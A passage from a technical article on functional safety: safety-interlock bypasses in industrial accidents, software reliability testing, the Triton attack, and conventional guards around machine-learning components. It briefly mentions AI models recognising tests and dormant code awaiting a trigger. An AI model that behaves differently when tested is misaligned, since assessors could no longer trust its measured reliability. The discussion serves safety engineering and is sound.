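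The gas concentration in the chamber was still about 18%. When a technician opened the door, gas reached the flame and ignited, and the fire travelled back through the duct and blew up the chamber. Flying glass injured four people in the control room, and the explosion disrupted operations for nine months. Three to seven people usually worked near the chambers, but none were there at the time.

The supervisor had the authority to approve the bypass but made the same mistake as the technicians, so the approval wasn't an independent check. A gas sensor in the chamber could have provided one, and two US safety bodies had recommended that the whole sterilisation industry monitor for explosive gas.

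### False trips or pressure to produce?

The investigators did not name needless trips as a root cause of any of these accidents, though staff who are tired of such trips may bypass a function. At Sterigenics, the technicians wanted to restore production. At Buncefield, the COMAH Competent Authority found a culture focused on keeping the process running, although the judge who sentenced the companies put more weight on slackness and complacency than on cost-cutting. The operator at Formosa seems to have thought a working interlock was faulty. Frequent false trips would make that mistake more likely, because people would learn that when an interlock blocks an action, the equipment is usually broken.

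In 2008, a vessel exploded during a start-up at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia, killing two workers and injuring eight. An interlock was designed to keep a chemical called methomyl out of the vessel until the vessel was hot enough. The interlock worked correctly, but the heater was too weak to reach the required temperature, so operators bypassed the interlock. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses*, the bypass was a longstanding practice that managers and engineers knew about. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* adds that the company restarted the unit too early, under pressure to resume production.

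The four accidents point to production pressure more than false trips as the motive for bypassing, though they can't show how common each motive is, since many bypasses never lead to an accident. The same pressure could lead people to disable guards on AI systems. False trips are also an unlikely motive for bypassing the tank's safety function, because its original design would trip unnecessarily only about once in 23 years. Tests and repairs give staff far more occasions to bypass it.

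### Remedies

Redundancy lets staff work on one device while another protects the process. If the tank has two shutdown valves and staff take one out of service, the function depends on the other, which is out of order only about 0.4% of the time if it is tested every six months. But redundancy wouldn't have helped at Formosa, where the hose acted directly on the valve, or at Sterigenics, where one password was enough to skip the whole safety step.

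Testing while the process runs avoids lost production, but it may require a bypass. Suppose each test of the tank's function takes eight hours, and the plant keeps running with the function in bypass:

| Test interval | PFD from hidden faults | PFD from bypass during tests | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0114 | 0.0009 | 0.0123 | SIL 1 |
| Six months | 0.0057 | 0.0018 | 0.0075 | SIL 2 |
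| Three months | 0.0028 | 0.0037 | 0.0065 | SIL 2 |
| One month | 0.0009 | 0.0110 | 0.0119 | SIL 1 |

Monthly tests are barely better than yearly ones, because the extra time in bypass cancels most of the benefit of finding faults sooner. The best interval is about three and a half months. Partial-stroke tests avoid this problem if the valve can still close on a demand during the test.

Designers can also make a dangerous bypass physically impossible. After Buncefield, TAV added a pin that stops the test lever from going below horizontal. Locks are less dependable. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each reactor's bottom valve had two locks, and a different person held the key to each. In May 2005 one of them gave their key to the other, who went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

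Software controls can have drawbacks too. Elliott recommends a system that won't end a bypass while the readings would trip the plant. This prevents a needless shutdown if the reading is false, but if the tank's pressure really is too high, it keeps the safety function off when it is needed.

After the Bayer explosion, investigators recommended that the company's hazard analyses specifically examine the risk of intentional bypassing, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017). The Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) also lists "Safety Interlock Disabling" among the issues in a later fire, in Texas in 2018.

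A plant could also count bypass time against the failure budget. With six-monthly tests, the tank's function has about 38 hours of budget to use each year. Two eight-hour tests in bypass leave 22 hours for repairs and everything else. Once staff have used those, they would have to stop the process before disabling the function again. Managers would see how much of the budget each bypass would use while they could still refuse it. The plant would still need rules for individual bypasses, because an hour without protection is far more dangerous during start-up than in steady operation.

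The count is also accurate only if the log is complete. The lowered lever at Buncefield and the hose at Formosa would have added no hours, because nobody recorded them. To catch such cases, a plant would need a sensor that detects the lever's position or whether the hose is connected.

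## Does the figure cover software faults, design mistakes and sabotage?

Suppose a programmer makes the logic unit discard any pressure reading far above the last one it accepted, so that electrical noise doesn't trip the tank's safety function. When the pressure climbs slowly, the valve closes as it should. But in one demand in fifty the pressure jumps, the logic unit discards every reading after the jump, and the inlet stays open. With six-monthly tests, the calculated PFD is still 0.0057, but the true PFD is about 0.026, which is only SIL 1.

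The calculation leaves out this fault because it is a systematic failure. The formula λDU × τ / 2 uses the rate at which working equipment breaks, but the programming mistake was there from the first day. A proof test that raises the pressure slowly won't reveal the mistake, however often staff repeat it. A second valve doesn't help, and every tank with the same program has the same fault.

Field data can include some kinds of mistake, as SINTEF's failure rates do, but not one in this plant's own program.

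### What the standards require instead

IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures mainly by regulating how people work. It grades a device's systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4, corresponding to the four SILs. The grade expresses confidence that the device is free enough of systematic faults for use at that level, provided the user follows the manufacturer's safety manual. A manufacturer can earn a grade by following the prescribed development methods or by showing a good enough record in the field. Two SC 2 devices can together count as SC 3, but only if one mistake is unlikely to disable both, which rules out two copies of the same sensor.

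The prescribed methods fill many tables, and Lundteigen reproduces two of them. These rows come from the tables for software and for system design:

| Measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: a language whose compiler checks how the program uses each variable | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Software: systematic or computer-aided checks of error-prone parts of the language | – | – | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
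| Design: documentation of each development step | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, medium | Mandatory, high |
| Design: inspections and walk-throughs | – | Recommended, low | Recommended, medium | Recommended, high |
| Design: formal methods, which describe the system mathematically | – | Recommended, low | Recommended, medium | Recommended, high |

"Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how effective the measure must be at preventing and revealing mistakes. A developer who omits a highly recommended measure has to explain why. Developers must choose at least one measure from a group that includes inspections and formal methods, so a SIL 3 design can comply without formal methods.

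Plant engineers mostly meet these rules through their programming tools. Lundteigen describes a safety controller from ABB that bans loops in programs written as text and allows flow-chart programs only up to SIL 2. If an engineer breaks certain rules, the tool will not load the program. This prevents many programming errors, but it would not stop the noise filter, which follows the rules but does the wrong thing.

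Someone other than the developers then has to assess the work. Part 1 of IEC 61508 requires at least an independent person at SIL 1, an independent person or department at SIL 2, an independent department or organisation at SIL 3, and an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option applies if, for example, the design is new or unusually complex.

In process plants, an assessment is mandatory before start-up and again at regular intervals, for example every five years. Lundteigen says that one or two people typically prepare for a few days and spend a day or two on the visit, checking a sample of the main documents. They would probably notice a missing hazard analysis but would need some luck to find the noise filter.

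### How often is the specification wrong?

The programmer may have followed the specification exactly, if it called for the filter. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses real incidents to show why control systems fail. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the HSE publication covers 34 incidents and sorts them by the phase in which the primary cause arose. The incident counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

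| Phase | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

In 22 of the 34 cases, the cause was already there when operation began.

The study is good evidence that specification mistakes are common, but it can't show what share of all failures they cause. HSE chose the 34 incidents as case studies to raise awareness, and even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Sorting the incidents by phase also doesn't show how many involved a component that wore out. The incidents date from before 1995, though HSE considered the lessons still valid in the 2003 edition.

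### How many tests would show that software is reliable?

It can make sense to give software a failure probability. The noise filter's program always responds to a jump in the same way, but nobody knows whether the next demand will be a jump. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also accept such a probability, although they are pessimistic about measuring it. Some engineers reject the idea. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that software doesn't corrode or wear out, and suggest that its reliability is either 1 or 0.

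If the software fails on a random demand with probability p, it passes n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, testers choose n so that software exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Limit on failure probability | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Time for 95% at one demand a minute |
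|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3 weeks |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 7 months |

The tank needs more than 299 tests for SIL 2 because hidden hardware faults already use up 0.0057 of the allowed 0.01. The software has to fit into the remaining 0.0043, and showing that it does takes 696 failure-free demands. The table in Part 7 of IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, is stricter. It lists 3,000 demands for SIL 2 at 95% confidence because it is based on the strict end of the band.

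Running 696 tests would almost certainly expose the problem with the noise filter, but only if about one test in fifty includes a pressure jump. The calculation is valid only if testers draw demands independently and in the same proportions as in real use. They also need a reliable way to judge each response. If the pass criteria treat jumps as noise, as the programmer did, the test will count a missed demand as a success. The software must also stay unchanged, because earlier results don't count for a corrected program.

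### Can testers meet the conditions?

Daniels and Tudor doubt it. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If someone starts it on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples don't meet the conditions for using the calculation.

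Ladkin is right about the mathematics, because 35,040 consecutive hours are not a random sample of dates. Testers who set the clock to random dates would have a 95% chance of hitting a leap day after about 4,400 tries, but they would first have to realise that the date matters. Daniels and Tudor are still right on their broader point that it is very hard to list everything a program depends on.

Independence is easier to defend for a function like the tank's, where demands are rare and the equipment returns to the same state between them. But even a small doubt about independence can matter a great deal. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who allows a 5% chance that successes cluster, perhaps because all the tests are too easy or the judge misses failures. They calculate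 the lowest confidence in a PFD below 0.0001 that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

The fall occurs because, after enough successes, poor tests become a more likely explanation than realistic ones. If the tests are all alike, a program with a PFD of 0.01 has a 99% chance of passing any number of them, whereas a program with a tiny but nonzero failure probability should eventually fail a realistic test. The same worry applies to AI models that can recognise tests. The fall depends on the assessor ruling out fault-free software. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor allows for that possibility.

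### Failure rates too low to test

Software that acts on demand can be tested in hours or months, but software that runs continuously can require impossibly long tests. The upper limit for SIL 4 is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a program is below this limit would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one copy. In a 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

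Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for t hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running another t hours without one. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing.

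Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures are usually found first and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli estimated that getting one experimental program to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take 42 years of testing to find the last of 17 faults, even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than real use.

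Another idea is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 10⁻², a million times higher. Testing for independence at this level would take as long as testing the whole system.

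Software versions tend to fail together for much the same reason as valves with a common design. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, and a mistake in the specification affects every team's version. Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the same data found that voting among three versions made the system five to nine times more reliable than a single version. That gain is worthwhile but far smaller than the millionfold improvement needed to turn 10⁻⁶ into 10⁻¹².

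### Limits on nuclear claims

Britain's nuclear industry responded by limiting the reliability that anyone could claim for software. Under draft guidance from 1991, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, the assumed PFD of safety-critical software could not be lower than 0.0001. A reactor that needs a lower figure must rely on more than one system. At the Sizewell B power station, according to Salako and Zhao, the target PFD was 0.001 for the software-based primary protection system and 0.0001 for the hardwired secondary system.

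Multiplying these targets gives 10⁻⁷. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a later article by the same two researchers, also gives this figure as the requirement for the whole protection system. The multiplication again assumes that failures are independent. Hardwired equipment can't contain the same software fault, but its designers and the software's designers may share a mistaken idea of which conditions are dangerous.

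Testing can help support such claims. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a book chapter on the method, reports that it has been used successfully to assess the protection software of British nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment and how results are judged now matter more than the number of tests. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because a protection system with a few lines of code is far easier to check than an air traffic control network.

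### Adding other evidence to the tests

Assessors can also apply Bayesian inference to software tests, but the answer can depend heavily on the prior, as with failure rates. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many tests would justify a 99% probability that a program handles its next 46 demands. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands.

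A more cautious assessor might use conservative Bayesian inference, which means stating only how likely the failure probability is to fall within a few broad ranges and assuming the worst case consistent with that. With one choice of ranges that matches the first assessor's beliefs, this method requires 46,861 failure-free demands, ten times as many. If one test fails, the total rises to 9,229 for the first assessor and 52,320 for the cautious one, assuming that the correction makes the software no better. Most of the apparent precision of the first answer therefore came from its assumed starting point.

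Good evidence from development can have the opposite effect. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the tank's program has no faults and assumes nothing about how bad it is otherwise. Salako and Muhammad's formula then gives at least a 97.4% probability, after 20 failure-free tests, that the program handles the next 20 demands, which is 20 years of operation. After 200 tests, the probability is at least 99.6%. A program known to have a PFD of 0.001 would have a 98% chance of handling the same 20 demands. But a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, because the assessor then knows that the program has a fault and has assumed no limit on how serious it is.

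### What does building to a level prove?

Felix Redmill, a British safety consultant, warned in 2000 that people misread integrity levels as proof of software reliability. Neither setting a required level nor following the prescribed methods shows that the finished program meets the target. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a level proves about a system.

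Under DO-178C, aviation's software standard, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", as quoted by Daniels and Tudor. Yet aviation also relies on prescribed methods. Because nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate, an earlier version of the standard accepted software based on good practice, which Littlewood and Strigini criticised.

The best defence of prescribed methods is that they provide a different kind of evidence. Careful specification, inspection and proof aim to remove every fault, so Littlewood and Strigini treat them as evidence that a program may be perfect, rather than evidence that it fails once in 1,000 demands. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes a theory of certification on this basis. Following a standard gives some confidence that the software has no faults,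 which supports a cautious prediction of failure-free operation, as in the 90% example.

The weak point is the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula shows roughly what record would justify it. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects and nobody had a prior opinion of it, the expected probability of success in the next project is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects would give 90%. But nobody can directly observe that a program has no faults, and the next project may differ from the earlier ones. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry still collected little evidence on how well its methods work, including how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Rushby and colleagues wanted to test their theory experimentally.

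For the tank, it is best to report the hardware's PFD of 0.0057 separately from the evidence about the software. A small invented number for software would make the total look complete without making it more reliable.

### Attackers

In 2017, attackers installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware could have let them disable automatic shutdowns. Some of the controllers detected a problem and shut down part of the plant, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack.

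A failure rate does not measure the likelihood of such an attack. The tank's safety function seldom fails when needed, because a hidden fault and a demand rarely coincide by chance. An attacker who controls both the safety function and the ordinary control system can disable the first and then use the second to raise the pressure. The attacker can also choose a day when staff have taken other protection out of service, or attack many plants with the same controller at once. Redundant channels offer little protection if the attacker can change the program in all of them.

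Testing doesn't put a limit on this risk either. Daniels and Tudor note that malicious code can stay inactive for years until a trigger its author chose, while the software otherwise works normally. The tank's 696 tests are drawn from ordinary demands, so they would probably never include that trigger. Ten years without an attack is also much weaker evidence than ten years without a seized valve, because attackers learn and can change their targets.

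Plants therefore need a separate security analysis. Lundteigen lists this analysis among the work that IEC 61511 requires plants to coordinate with the design of the safety system. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 grades protection by the skill and resources of the attacker it should withstand, rather than by a failure probability. Equipment that an attacker can't reach through a network also helps. The tank's relief valve is purely mechanical and would still open in nine cases out of ten, even if an attacker had rewritten the program that closes the inlet.

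## Can a machine-learning component be given an integrity level?

An inspector who reads the tank's program closely enough can find the faulty noise filter, because a programmer wrote it as an explicit rule. A machine-learning model contains no such rule, because its developers choose only a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. By combining readings from several sensors, a model might detect a dangerous condition in the tank before any reading reaches a fixed trip point. But IEC 61508 doesn't yet offer a way to give the model an integrity level for this task, and the methods that researchers have proposed work only if engineers know which inputs it will receive.

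### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

In July 2026, Lundteigen wrote that the 2010 edition, which is still in force, does not permit AI. She points to properties that safety software should have under Part 3 but that are hard to show for a trained model. The specification should be correct, but for a trained model it is mostly implicit in the training data. The design should be free of faults, but nobody can review a model's numbers line by line as they would a program. Engineers should understand the software well enough to verify it fully, but few trained models are transparent enough for that. The software's behaviour should be predictable, but a model may act unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance degrades.

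The standard advises against a particular use of AI rather than banning AI altogether. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, quotes the Part 3 entry "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", which is marked as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Part 7 describes this technique as AI that helps to forecast faults, correct them and supervise the system. Braband and Schäbe argue that a model doing the control system's ordinary work is a feature of the system rather than a reaction to its faults. On their reading, the entry doesn't cover a model that decides when to close the tank's inlet.

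This helps a developer very little, because even if no clause forbids the model, the developer still has to show the properties on Lundteigen's list. Her conclusion therefore holds in practice.

### A grading of uses and technologies

The main guidance so far is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It grades each application by how the AI is used. The examples in the table are invented for the tank.

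| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions | A model decides when to close the inlet |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make its decisions | A model looks for signs that the pressure sensor is failing |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | An AI tool writes the shutdown program |
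| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A model controls the outlet valve, which changes how often the pressure reaches the trip point |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | A model on an isolated computer forecasts production |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II those standards are not fully sufficient, and for Class III existing techniques don't work. A small model that follows a known physical law would probably be Class I. A large network that recognises images would be much harder to place in Class I, because no scientific theory links the pixels to the answer.

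TR 5469 gives advice and is now being turned into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside the existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3 will contain worked examples. Voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described the specification as under development.

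The coming third edition of IEC 61508 relies on these classes. The draft of Part 1 that IEC circulated applies on its own to Class I software, and in combination with TS 22440 to Class II software. If the third edition comes out before TS 22440, the rules for Class II software will be incomplete until TS 22440 is published. The draft of Part 1 does not apply to Class III software. The draft scope of Part 3, as shown by BSI, mentions Class III but does not make clear whether the standard applies to it.

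A note in the draft of Part 1 allows engineers to apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore sell a SIL 3 computer running a Class III model. The level would describe how rarely the computer fails, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a rating of the model's decisions.

### Spending part of the failure budget on the model

Braband and Schäbe propose counting a model's mistakes in the failure budget, with part of the allowed PFD assigned to the hardware and the rest to the model. Their example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number, and the same steps work for the tank.

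Suppose a model gives the tank a danger score, and the function closes the inlet whenever the score is above a threshold z. In dangerous conditions, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model misses a dangerous condition is

α = Φ((z − m) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A lower threshold means fewer misses.

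Developers can only estimate m and σ from recorded examples. They therefore replace each estimate with a pessimistic limit, a low one for m and a high one for σ, and accept a probability γ that each limit is wrong. The model's charge against the budget is α + 2γ. For a SIL 1 function, Braband and Schäbe divide the limit of 0.1 equally between hardware and model, and split the model's share as

0.05 = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

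Suppose the recorded dangerous conditions have an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while normal conditions have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Keeping α at 0.025 gives these results:

| Dangerous conditions on record | Pessimistic mean | Pessimistic standard deviation | Threshold | Normal readings above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10 | 1 | 8.04 | 0.12% |
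| 1,000 | 9.93 | 1.05 | 7.87 | 0.21% |
| 20 | 9.46 | 1.55 | 6.42 | 7.8% |

When data is scarce, the plant has more needless trips. If the model gave one independent score an hour, a threshold based on 20 examples would trip the tank almost twice a day. Even with unlimited data, the tank would trip about every five weeks, compared with once in 23 years for the original design.

Much of the confidence in the calculation comes from the assumed bell shape. With that assumption, 20 dangerous conditions that the model recognised correctly support a miss probability of 2.5%. Without it, they would show only, with 97.5% confidence, that the model misses fewer than 17% of dangerous conditions. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because a real developer does not know the true distribution. They illustrate the danger of assuming one with four well-known data sets whose summary statistics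 agree to two decimal places. One set is scattered around a straight line, one follows a curve, and single extreme points distort the other two.

### Do a model's errors behave like random failures?

A trained model's error is a systematic failure. If the model gives the wrong output for a certain pattern of readings, the fault has been present since training ended, and the error will recur every time that pattern appears until somebody changes the model. A valve that seizes, by contrast, was working before and will work again once repaired.

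As with the noise filter, neither more frequent proof tests nor a second copy of the model would help. Identical copies given the same sensor readings make the same mistakes, so if one copy misses 5% of dangerous conditions, two copies also miss 5%, rather than the 0.25% they would miss if their errors were independent.

Repeated readings are just as misleading, because successive readings during a pressure rise are nearly alike. A model that misreads the first may misread them all, even if it produces a new score every second. If its errors were independent, it would almost certainly recognise the danger within a few seconds.

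Braband and Schäbe are still right that such errors can have a probability, because nobody knows what the next demand will look like, as with the noise filter. For one function with a known mix of demands, adding the model's error probability to the hardware's PFD gives a sensible total. This doesn't work when the mix is unknown, and the total can't be used to predict what a spare channel would achieve.

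Later guidance has mostly taken the other approach. TR 5469 has a section on design with statistical evaluation, but it generally extends the existing measures against systematic failures to suit AI. Braband and Schäbe ended by challenging researchers to find checkable assumptions that would support a safety case for a model that sorts points in a plane into two groups, given only a set of points already sorted by an unknown rule. If that is impossible, they argue, at least some kinds of AI have no place in safety functions.

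### Weighting errors by use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, made the mix of inputs part of the calculation. They wanted the probability that a model misclassifies a random input from real use. The method divides all possible inputs into small cells and estimates the model's error probability in each. It then weights each cell by how often its inputs occur in operation, which engineers call the operational profile:

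error probability = sum over all cells of (share of use × error probability in the cell)

The estimate for a cell also covers small variations of the inputs. Image classifiers in particular can change their answer after a tiny alteration to the picture, so one correct answer is weak evidence that similar inputs will be classified correctly. Dong and colleagues rely on cells small enough that everything inside belongs to the same class, so they know the right answer for every variation.

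Three very large cells are enough to show the arithmetic for the tank. The error rates are invented, and both plants use the same model.

| Kind of pressure rise | Model's error | Share of demands, plant A | Contribution, plant A | Share of demands, plant B | Contribution, plant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1% | 90% | 0.0009 | 82% | 0.0008 |
| Fast | 1% | 8% | 0.0008 | 8% | 0.0008 |
| Sudden jump | 10% | 2% | 0.0020 | 10% | 0.0100 |
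| Total | | 100% | 0.0037 | 100% | 0.0116 |

With six-monthly tests, the tank's hardware has a PFD of 0.0057. Adding the model raises this to 0.0094 at plant A, just within SIL 2, and to 0.0173 at plant B, which is SIL 1. A manufacturer therefore can't print one error probability on the model's data sheet the way it prints a failure rate for a valve. A test set with equal numbers of each kind of rise would give an error probability of 3.7%, ten times the true figure for plant A.

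The method needs a trustworthy profile, and rare conditions are the hardest to estimate. If plant A's records contain no sudden jumps because they cover only a few years, the calculation gives jumps no weight and the total falls to less than half. The number of cells can also be too large. Three sensors with ten ranges each make 1,000 cells, while a picture of only 100 pixels with ten brightness levels makes 10¹⁰⁰. Dong and colleagues extended an earlier version of their method to handle large problems better, and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

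One of them, Zhao, then worked with Salako on the 2022 analysis of software tests, and their doubts about independence also apply to tests of a model. Industry has meanwhile worked on a less demanding idea, the operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions under which an AI system is meant to work. A German specification from 2025 defines it for railways. For a model that inspects welds, experts set limits on the brightness of the images, their rotation (30 degrees either way) and the shift of the part (5 millimetres). Such limits let a monitor reject unfamiliar inputs, but a failure probability also depends on how often each permitted input occurs.

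### Accuracy and failures per hour

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, note in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, which they find far short of railway limits. At SIL 4, the strictest level, these limits allow fewer than 10⁻⁸ hazardous failures per hour for each function. On the Copenhagen metro, speed control is a SIL 4 function and door control is SIL 3. Railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting an obstacle on the track.

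The conclusion is probably right, but the two figures have different units. Accuracy is a share of inputs, while the railway limit is a number of failures per hour. To compare them, engineers multiply the number of obstacles per hour by the probability of missing one, just as they multiply the tank's demand rate by its PFD.

| Obstacles on the track | Missed per hour if the system misses 1% | Detection rate needed to miss 10⁻⁸ per hour |
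|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 10⁻² | 99.999999% |
| One in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 99.999% |
| One in 100,000 hours (11 years) | 10⁻⁷ | 99.9% |

A detector that misses 1% of obstacles falls short in every row, by factors ranging from ten to a million. It still misses 1% when obstacles are rare. Under IEC 61508, a function that acts once in 11 years gets its level from its probability of failure on demand (PFD), and a PFD of 0.01 is only SIL 1.

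Published accuracy may also be the wrong number to use in this calculation, which needs the share of obstacles missed in real use. If 1% of the test images contain an obstacle, a model that never reports one is 99% accurate and misses every obstacle. A train's camera also takes many images of each obstacle. At ten images a second for 20 seconds, a model with a 1% miss rate per image would practically never miss an obstacle in all 200 images if its errors were independent. But if the model can't detect a fallen tree in fog, it may miss the tree in all 200.

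### A conventional function as guard

Engineers can avoid giving a machine-learning component an integrity level by assigning the level to another part of the system. According to Braband and Schäbe, engineers can use AI without an extensive safety assessment if its mistakes have no critical consequences, or if a simpler conventional system, with the necessary SIL, checks for dangerous decisions and blocks them.

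The tank already has such a guard. If the plant lets a model control the outlet valve, the pressure sensor, logic unit and shutdown valve still close the inlet at the trip point, with the same PFD as before. The plant doesn't have to estimate the model's accuracy, but it has to track how often the model drives the pressure to the trip point. If demands rise from one a year to two, the function misses a demand about every 88 years instead of every 176. Staff can count demands, which are far more frequent than missed ones.

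Flehmig and colleagues designed a system on this principle for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen, which burns at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. An emergency shutdown built on a conventional logic unit stops the transfer automatically if the gas reaches 4%. One AI model estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking, and another forecasts where the gas will spread, with an estimate of the forecast's certainty, so that operators can act before the shutdown is triggered. The models advise operators and do not control any equipment. The design is a study and has not been installed. The team tested the models on an open data set from a channel because no such data exist for a ship's tank room. The forecasts had an average error of about 0.018 in concentration, compared with ±0.01 for the sensors.

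One further component rejects faulty input data, another checks for inputs unlike the training data and for unusual activity inside the models, and a human supervisor can overrule the AI's result. TR 5469 suggests similar safeguards, including a non-AI backup that takes over when a detector finds a problem, and limits that keep the AI's actions within a safe range.

Flehmig and colleagues assign their AI to usage level D, which means that it has no effect on the safety function. That seems too favourable. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, and these forecasts are meant to reduce demands on the shutdown. A falsely reassuring forecast could increase them. The AI and the shutdown also use the same sensors. If a sensor reads too low, the early warning and the shutdown may both fail, so a risk analysis should not count the warning as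 an independent layer of protection.

A guard of this kind needs a limit that simple equipment can measure, such as a pressure or a gas concentration. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller may be unable to handle images reliably. A pressure switch cannot distinguish a child on the track from a shadow, so the tasks engineers most want AI to do are often the hardest to guard.

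For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, supplements the industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers derive safety requirements for the AI from the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs and weaknesses found in operation. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component that has to meet the strictest automotive level, ASIL D, with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower level such as ASIL B, and with a verified way to reach a safe state. Because a monitor that meets only the lower level cannot meet the whole requirement by itself, the AI component has to supply the rest of the risk reduction, and its developers still have to estimate how often it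 is wrong.

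## How would a failure budget limit what an AI agent may do?

An AI agent carries out tasks by acting through software tools, for instance by changing a database, issuing a refund or booking a flight. For the tank, engineers start from a tolerable accident frequency and an estimated demand rate, and calculate how rarely the safety function may fail. An agent's owner can turn the relation round, starting from an estimate of how often the agent fails and calculating how much it may do:

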